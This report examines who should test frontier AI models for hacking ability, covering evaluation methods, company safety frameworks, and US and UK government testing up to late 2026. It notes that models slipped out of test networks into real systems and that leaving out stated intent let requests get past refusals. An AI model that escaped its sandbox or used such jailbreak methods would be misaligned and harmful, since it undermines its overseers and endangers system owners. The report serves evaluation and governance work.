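# Who should test frontier AI models for hacking ability: government agencies or the companies that build them

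## What is a cyber capability test of an AI model, and who can run one?

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can find security flaws in computer systems, exploit them, or chain several of them together into an attack. These tests matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. By December 2026, the best of them could break into a simulated company network without human help. Attackers can use this ability to find flaws, but so can system owners who want to repair them. Removing it would therefore hurt defenders too, so the alternative is to measure how much of it each new model has.

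People disagree about who should do the testing. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models before they sell them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same models with the companies' consent. In the United States, a small centre in the Commerce Department is responsible for some of the testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government systems, is responsible for some classified testing. European law gives a regulator its own powers, and private firms also run tests.

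### What the tests measure

The basic unit of a cyber capability test is the capture-the-flag task, an exercise borrowed from hacking competitions. The task's builder sets up a small target, such as a web application with a flaw in its login page, and hides a short string of text (the flag) where only a successful intruder could read it. The model gets a description of the goal and some tools, typically a command line on an isolated machine. It inspects the target, guesses at a weakness, writes and runs some code, reads the output and tries again. If it gets in, it submits the flag, and a script compares the string with the right answer. Because no one has to judge the quality of the attack, evaluators can easily repeat a task. They need to do this because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. The scores in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*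 are averages over five or ten attempts.

These tasks vary enormously in difficulty. In *Cybench* (2024), a public collection of them, the first human solution in competition took two minutes for one task and more than six hours for another. Researchers can use timings like these to calculate a model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of hacking task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's own collection and that the model processes no more than 2.5 million tokens (units of text) on each. The human times are less certain than they look, because AISI timed real experts on only a little over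 a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the others.

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill in isolation, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps. To test whether a model can carry out a long attack, evaluators build a simulated network called a cyber range. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model starts with access to part of the network, as if an employee had opened a malicious attachment. It maps the machines it can reach, looks for a flaw or a carelessly stored password that opens another machine, moves to that machine, and tries to turn an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's. It repeats this process until it controls the whole network. Evaluators count the steps completed, so a model that gets stuck halfway still gets a meaningful score.

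Both formats make the attacker's job easier than it would be against a real target. In a capture-the-flag task, the model knows there is something to find. The ranges that AISI used in spring 2026 had no defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. Even Zero Energy, a much harder range that AISI reported on in December 2026, had no security team on duty, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model may also solve a challenge from memory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the large developers' industry body, warns that models may have seen published solutions to some challenges during training.

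The Forum also lists question-and-answer tests of security knowledge, red-teaming (in which human specialists probe a model freely), and controlled trials. In a controlled trial, one group attempts a hacking task with the model's help and another attempts it with a different tool, such as a search engine. Only the trial directly measures what a model adds to a human attacker. A range measures what the model can do by itself, and a model could do well in the trial and poorly on the range, or the reverse.

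### Elicitation

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the evaluator tries to draw out its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, includes the tools, prompts, computing budget and repeated attempts given to the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how staff spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around a single model, without changing the model itself. Its success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original setup needed.

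The token budget matters in the same way. AISI deliberately set a low limit of 2.5 million tokens in its time-horizon work to keep results comparable from year to year. On its ranges it allowed up to 100 million, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. There is no common standard for these test conditions, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that this makes it hard to compare different developers' results.

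If a model succeeds at a task, the test shows that it can do that task, at least under those conditions. A failure shows only that this tester, with these tools and this budget, did not get the model to do it, and a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service may keep trying for longer. Because results depend on the tester's tools and budget, two competent testers can publish different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake.

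### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

Companies add safeguards to the models they release to stop them from helping with harmful requests. Some safeguards come from training the model to refuse, and others are separate systems that watch conversations and block or report what looks dangerous. A capability test measures what the model could do if these safeguards failed, so evaluators often work with a version that has reduced safeguards or none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the two OpenAI models ran without their cyber safeguards and that the results do not describe the product the public can use.

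A safeguards test leaves the model's protections on while evaluators look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or disguising requests that gets past those protections. The usual measures are how often the model refuses and how long an expert needs to break it. By December 2025, AISI had jailbroken every system it had tested, each time with a method that worked across many kinds of harmful request. One model took ten minutes of expert time, while another that came out six months later took more than seven hours. Those two attacks sought help with biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse. For hacking, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

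Neither a capability test nor a refusal test is much use alone. A 91.5% refusal rate would be less reassuring for a model that can take over a network than for one that can barely hack, since an attacker can keep asking. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test before they add any safeguards, after they add them, and as close to release as possible, because late training can change what a model can do. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are a special case because users can cheaply remove the refusals and switch off any monitoring. For these models, the capability score comes close to measuring the risk.

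### What hangs on the result

Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' cyber thresholds mostly concern models that either give people with little expertise significant help with a sophisticated attack or can carry out an attack from start to finish on their own. "Significant" has no agreed meaning, so developers rely heavily on judgement when they use a test score to decide what to do.

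OpenAI's framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model is Critical if, among other things, it can plan and execute a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company treated that uncertainty as reason enough to act, and the stronger refusals it described in September were part of its response.

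A developer can also restrict who gets the model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Later that month AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it comparable to Mythos Preview, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on general release. The two companies had made different decisions about models with similar scores. Test results inform the decision to release a model, but its owner makes that decision unless a law or an agreement requires otherwise.

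The last use of a test result is to warn defenders. On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published its Zero Energy findings, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A warning gives defenders time to respond. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the gap between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can cheaply use it. Defenders appear to be using that gap. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the project behind the widely used Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, while experts had not yet seen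 a matching rise in attacks.

### Five arrangements and three yardsticks

The simplest arrangement is for the company to test its own model and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a release. Under a voluntary agreement, the company also lets a government body test the model, usually before release, and can in principle stop doing so. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both work this way. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

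In classified state testing, a security agency does the work. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2026, the NSA's director decides whether a model exceeds a secret threshold of hacking ability. Testing under legal powers does not need the company's consent, because a statute requires the company to test or lets a regulator demand access. The European Union's AI Act is the main example. Finally, third-party evaluators are neither developers nor governments. Some act as auditors and also check whether a company follows its own rules.

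In practice these arrangements overlap. The private firm Irregular published its own assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in September 2026. The Decoder reported that Irregular had also helped build the advanced tasks in AISI's government test suite.

Three criteria help in comparing testers. The first is access: which version of the model the tester gets, with or without safeguards, how early, and for how long. Even small differences in access can change the result. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range called "Cooling Tower", the model could not complete it. Anthropic then supplied a newer version of the same model, which completed the range in three of ten attempts. A tester with only the older version would have understated the danger.

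A good test needs people who can build hard tasks and get the best out of a model, money for computing, and a network that the model can't get out of. The network matters because in the summer of 2026 some models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real computer systems during security tests, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Resources differ widely even between governments. CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, ABC News reported in November in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

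The last criterion is legitimacy, meaning whether people not involved in the test have good reason to accept the result. It depends on who pays the tester, whether the tester gains from a particular result, how much it publishes, and who can hold it accountable for mistakes. A security agency that publishes nothing would do badly on legitimacy even if it had excellent access and skill.

### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

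- **November 2023:** Britain and the United States each announce an AI Safety Institute, and the British one begins testing models.
- **August 2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic sign agreements that give the US institute access to new models before release.
- **February 2025:** Britain renames its body the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department turns the US institute into CAISI.
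- **August 2025:** The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **December 2025:** AISI publishes its first public account of trends across two years of testing.
- **April 2026:** Mythos Preview becomes the first model to complete "The Last Ones".
- **June 2026:** The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warns that AI will transform hacking within months. The Trump administration has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing capability reports, writes Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.
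- **August 2026:** The White House declares its voluntary testing framework final without releasing it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
- **September 2026:** The framework is still secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports. President Trump asks AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact.
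- **October 2026:** The administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
- **December 2026:** AISI announces that two OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy, and admits that the speed of progress caught it off guard, as Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

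## How do AI companies test their own models for hacking ability?

Companies usually begin with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI, what they would attack and what stops them today. According to the Frontier Model Forum, staff write out an attack as a sequence of steps, from studying the target to the final theft or damage. They look for the steps where an attacker of a given skill gets stuck, then ask whether the model would help that attacker get past them. For example, if a criminal can already write a convincing fake email but can't find a new flaw in a browser, a useful test would concentrate on finding browser flaws.

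How much a company's tests reveal depends on which attackers it has in mind. The frameworks of the Forum's members generally set no threshold for how much a model can help highly skilled, well-funded groups, although the Forum concedes that these groups may be able to do the most harm. A company could run every test in its framework and still learn little about how much its model would help a foreign intelligence service.

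### Finding tasks that a model can still fail

Next, the company chooses tasks, but even good ones quickly become too easy for newer models. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By the time OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026, its models were doing so well on its own capture-the-flag set that the company had stopped using the set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the replacements, most of which start from flaws in real software.

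One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets the source code, a short description of a flaw and the patch that repaired it, and has to build a working attack on the unrepaired version. A grading program checks for 16 signs of progress, ending with the ability to run any code. Astra scored 100% on the test, which allows five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks for that flaw if one attempt succeeds completely.

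OpenAI did not trust the perfect score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used that to break in. So staff built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, it also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second result is much better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised the answers.

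Another in-house test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 tasks based on the kinds of software OpenAI runs in its own systems. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. OpenAI uses the test partly to decide where to strengthen its own defences, a use an outside tester would not have for it.

### Elicitation inside the company

These automated tests give the model a narrow target. OpenAI's top threshold is about attacking well-protected systems without human help, so its security experts also tested Astra on a widely used browser and on the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (other AI workers it could direct). The experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

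After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in the operating system and used one to gain administrator access, all within 12 hours. OpenAI still calls its test results a lower bound.

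A company can also fail to bring out the full ability of its own model when testing it. Anthropic's web page for its safety policy includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). In that review, the company admits that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the omission had hidden much ability, but it had missed easy, well-known techniques despite having full access to the model.

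### The thresholds and the people who apply them

The company then compares the evidence with the threshold in its safety framework. The Forum advises against relying on any single test and admits that nobody knows which combination of results is enough.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, rates a model "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking on a large scale. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, or if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, that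 duty begins during development.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the Preparedness Framework would change again.

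Google DeepMind had one cyber threshold when the Forum compared its members' frameworks in January 2026. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company can't establish that from a test score alone, because it also has to estimate how many more attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework 12% for risk governance, which includes who is accountable for such decisions, compared with 35% for OpenAI's and 49% for Anthropic's.

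Anthropic no longer has a cyber threshold in its main safety policy. In January 2026 the Forum still listed one, for models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February. The version that took effect on 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and for automated research. Anthropic must cover these dangers in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, but covering hacking is optional. It deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

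At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision on a risk report and any release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models.

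### From the decision to the system card

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a threshold can affect a release. OpenAI first warned that the model might be Critical on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a day after reaching that conclusion. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released it two days later.

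OpenAI still released Astra, but the finding led it to limit who could use the model's strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers would get Astra within days, while only a small group of trusted testers would get those abilities.

The system card, released with the model, includes evidence that seems to conflict with OpenAI's conclusion. The outside firm Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol 34, but Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, reported breaking into a browser and an operating system that they called hardened. Both teams may be right, since they used different targets and the Forum found little agreement on what counts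 as the best available security. But the Critical threshold depends on what "hardened" means, and outsiders can't settle whether OpenAI's targets qualified because the company withheld the product names and configurations to protect systems that might not yet be fixed.

System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI revised its discussion of Astra's alignment tests six days after release and corrected the results of a misconfigured health test later in September. It recorded both changes in a public log.

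### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the results of its own tests. It offered the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally capable tool.

Anthropic's policy probably did not require this restriction. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April, and the company's summaries of the changes in that version and the next two do not mention hacking, so the April policy most likely had no cyber threshold either. Version 3.1 also clarified that Anthropic remained free to take measures such as pausing development even when the policy did not require them. The restriction therefore looks like a choice by management. That made it quick and flexible, but the policy gave outsiders no way to hold Anthropic to it and set no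 condition for ending it.

AISI's tests confirmed Anthropic's finding. But one company's restraint provides a head start only until a competitor releases a comparable model, and in this case GPT-5.5 was on general release before the month was over.

Anthropic had used a similar argument to justify its February rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organisation that studies AI governance, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic held back alone anyway, at least for a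 time, but the public can't count on a company to do more than its policy requires.

### Moonshot removes hacking material from training

Developers cannot restrict access to an open-weight model once they release it, so the Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its model worse at hacking. It removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous model's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

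Removing the obvious attack material therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. The effect may have been limited because finding and repairing flaws takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them, and a model that writes good code will have learned a lot of it from ordinary programming material. Once Moonshot made the parameters public on 4 November, users could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

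Moonshot could compare scores with and without the removal to see how much it had achieved, which outside testers usually cannot do because they get only the finished model.

### What the published frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who is responsible. Each framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

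Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The benchmark describes mature industries with decades of practice, and the researchers chose it knowing that AI companies would fall short. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors. That figure is harder to dismiss because it combines only promises that AI companies have already made.

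The study found the frameworks especially weak on independent checks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and most had no executive dedicated to managing risk. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because many thresholds use words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

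The scores cover only the written frameworks, so a company with careful testers and a vague framework would score badly, while one that broke detailed promises would score well. The researchers also checked whether a framework described a process, but didn't judge its quality. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite, so we can't use it to judge the current version.

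### The case for company testing, and the case against

The developer has full access to the model before anyone else. It can test unfinished versions, remove the safeguards, read the model's reasoning and compare training methods. It also knows when the training data ended, which let OpenAI build a set of flaws that Astra had never seen. The developer can also act on a result immediately. OpenAI announced new controls on Astra within a day of its first warning, almost four weeks before release, when it could still change both the training and the security around the model. A tester who gets a model shortly before release has fewer options.

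A company that tests its own model also profits from releasing it. It writes the threshold, decides whether the model has reached it, and chooses what to tell the public. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, praised OpenAI for disclosing facts about Astra that went against the company's interest, but objected that "Critical" is a point on OpenAI's own scale and that OpenAI made the assessment. A threshold's wording can also be a problem. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high, and warned that models might greatly strengthen human hackers before they automated anything.

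In Stelling and colleagues' study, the clearest example of the danger is Elon Musk's company xAI. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although it promised in its framework to share test results. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded specific thresholds in a draft of that framework. The final version, which xAI published in August, did not include those thresholds.

Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It says in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In the meantime it promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, let staff report violations anonymously, and commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. It also plans to use reviewers who have no financial interest in the company. An industry accord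 in September 2026 also addressed external auditors. But Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A model that was dangerous only because it could hack would not automatically trigger a review.

OpenAI points out that its framework has already led it to publicly place its own model at the highest danger level, accept delays, and promise to work with government agencies and outside safety organisations on the tests. This counts against the suspicion that a company will never find its own product dangerous. But announcing that a model is dangerous also advertises that it is powerful, so the Astra and Mythos Preview decisions are weaker evidence of self-restraint than they first appear. The harder case is a model that lands just below a threshold, where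 the company gets no publicity for caution and it alone decides whether the evidence justifies a delay.

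## What do companies agree to when they let the US Commerce Department test their models?

By May 2026, five developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in August 2024, and the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. No law requires the companies to take part.

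OpenAI and Anthropic have renegotiated the terms they accepted in 2024. The new terms reflect the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that both partnerships continued under updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do, and usually neither party can enforce them in court.

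### What CAISI gets

The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its public release, and do research with the developer. NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so they may not always do so. This matters because when a model refuses a task, the tester can't tell whether it could have done it.

CAISI can also test in classified settings, presumably so that evaluators can draw on secret knowledge of real attacks without revealing it to the company. Staff from other parts of government may join in. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies that CAISI convenes. (The NSA's own classified testing rests on a separate executive order.)

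In return, the companies get one main point of contact in government for testing and hear what the evaluators found. The government learns what the newest models can do and how American developers compare with foreign ones.

### What the agreements leave open

NIST's announcement summarises the agreements but doesn't include their text. It doesn't specify how long before release a company must hand over a model, whether CAISI needs the company's approval to publish a result, or what happens if a test finds something alarming. An executive order in June 2026 partly addressed the timing. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, it called for a framework in which companies could give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed 90 days. The framework is also voluntary and sets no minimum period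 for access.

CAISI has no legal power to demand a model, order a fix or delay a release. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* said in August that CAISI therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. The article also reported that in May the Commerce Department had deleted a webpage describing the agreement with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and never explained why.

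### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The public knows very little about what most of them found. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", which suggests that developers have fixed flaws CAISI reported. But its announcement doesn't describe any flaws, give the number fixed or mention a release that changed because of a test. These fixes may be the most useful result of the agreements, but outsiders have no way to check them.

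NIST's list of the centre's publications includes a joint pre-release test with Britain from when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The capability evaluations on the list from after the June 2025 relaunch are all of Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison.

### Testing Chinese models without an agreement

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so CAISI needed no permission to test the Chinese ones. It started with DeepSeek's models in 2025 and tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. To test GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, CAISI downloaded the parameters and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

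CAISI combines scores from many tests into one figure using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that equals 50% when ability matches difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results, then scales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

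NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, scores OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. That gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a task, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. CAISI attributes the difference to DeepSeek picking which tests to report. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and two of them used non-public tasks.

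The eight-month figure is a weak measure of hacking ability, however, because it averages five subjects with equal weight. The only hacking test in this evaluation was CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks from a training platform built at Arizona State University. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46%. DeepSeek's 32% is an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the tasks and used the statistical method to fill in the rest.

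The evidence on GLM-5.2 is better. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws that OpenAI also used to test Astra. CAISI scored each model by the share of all signs of progress it achieved, so CAISI's percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
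| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was further behind the frontier in overall ability, where it was closer to a model from six months earlier. Britain's AISI ran its own tests and found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking, depending on the task.

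The comparison still depended on American companies' cooperation. CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that the public can't get, with system-level safeguards (the separate filters around the model) switched off. Without those versions, CAISI could still have measured GLM-5.2, but refusals might have lowered the American models' scores and made the gap look smaller than it was.

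The assessment also shows how easily a safeguards test can mislead. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when CAISI used a published jailbreak. But the model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks it was given, which involve writing a working attack but don't state any bad intent, so an attacker could avoid refusals by leaving out the motive.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

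CAISI tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, with AISI and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model came out. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the best American models. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

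The most worrying result doesn't show up in the averages. Kimi K3 took over the whole undefended network in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do that only three months earlier, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3. The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

By September the gap had narrowed again. On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment calling Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had justified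 withholding Mythos Preview by predicting that such models would spread, so CAISI's separate assessment is useful support.

### Are the tests of Chinese models fair?

CAISI has a stake in how these comparisons turn out. When Lutnick relaunched the centre in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", so it promotes one of the sides it judges. Its first DeepSeek report gave critics grounds to object. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* faulted the models for lagging in "adoption" as well as performance, cost and security, although the number of people using a model doesn't show whether it is safe.

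The 2026 reports are harder to dismiss as advocacy. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking (hidden instructions that turn an AI agent against its user) better than other open-weight models. AISI does not promote American industry, and its results for GLM-5.2 roughly agree with CAISI's.

The token limit is a more serious technical weakness. CAISI capped each capture-the-flag attempt at one million "weighted" tokens, a measure in which each token the model writes counts as one and each token it reads counts as less. Because the cap is so low, the scores are more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how dangerous they are.

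### Two directors in four months

CAISI kept losing its leaders while it was publishing these results. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department replaced him before he had completed the formalities of joining. Other outlets wrote that officials had pushed him out after four days, and The Next Web attributed this to his ties to Anthropic. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

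Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The Commerce Department was therefore relying on Anthropic's consent to test its models while the Pentagon was punishing the company.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. The three new company agreements came within two weeks of Fall's appointment. He resigned in August after about three months, and an official said the appointment had been "always intended to be temporary". Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only at the end of June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November that it still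 had not.

### The order to stop publishing

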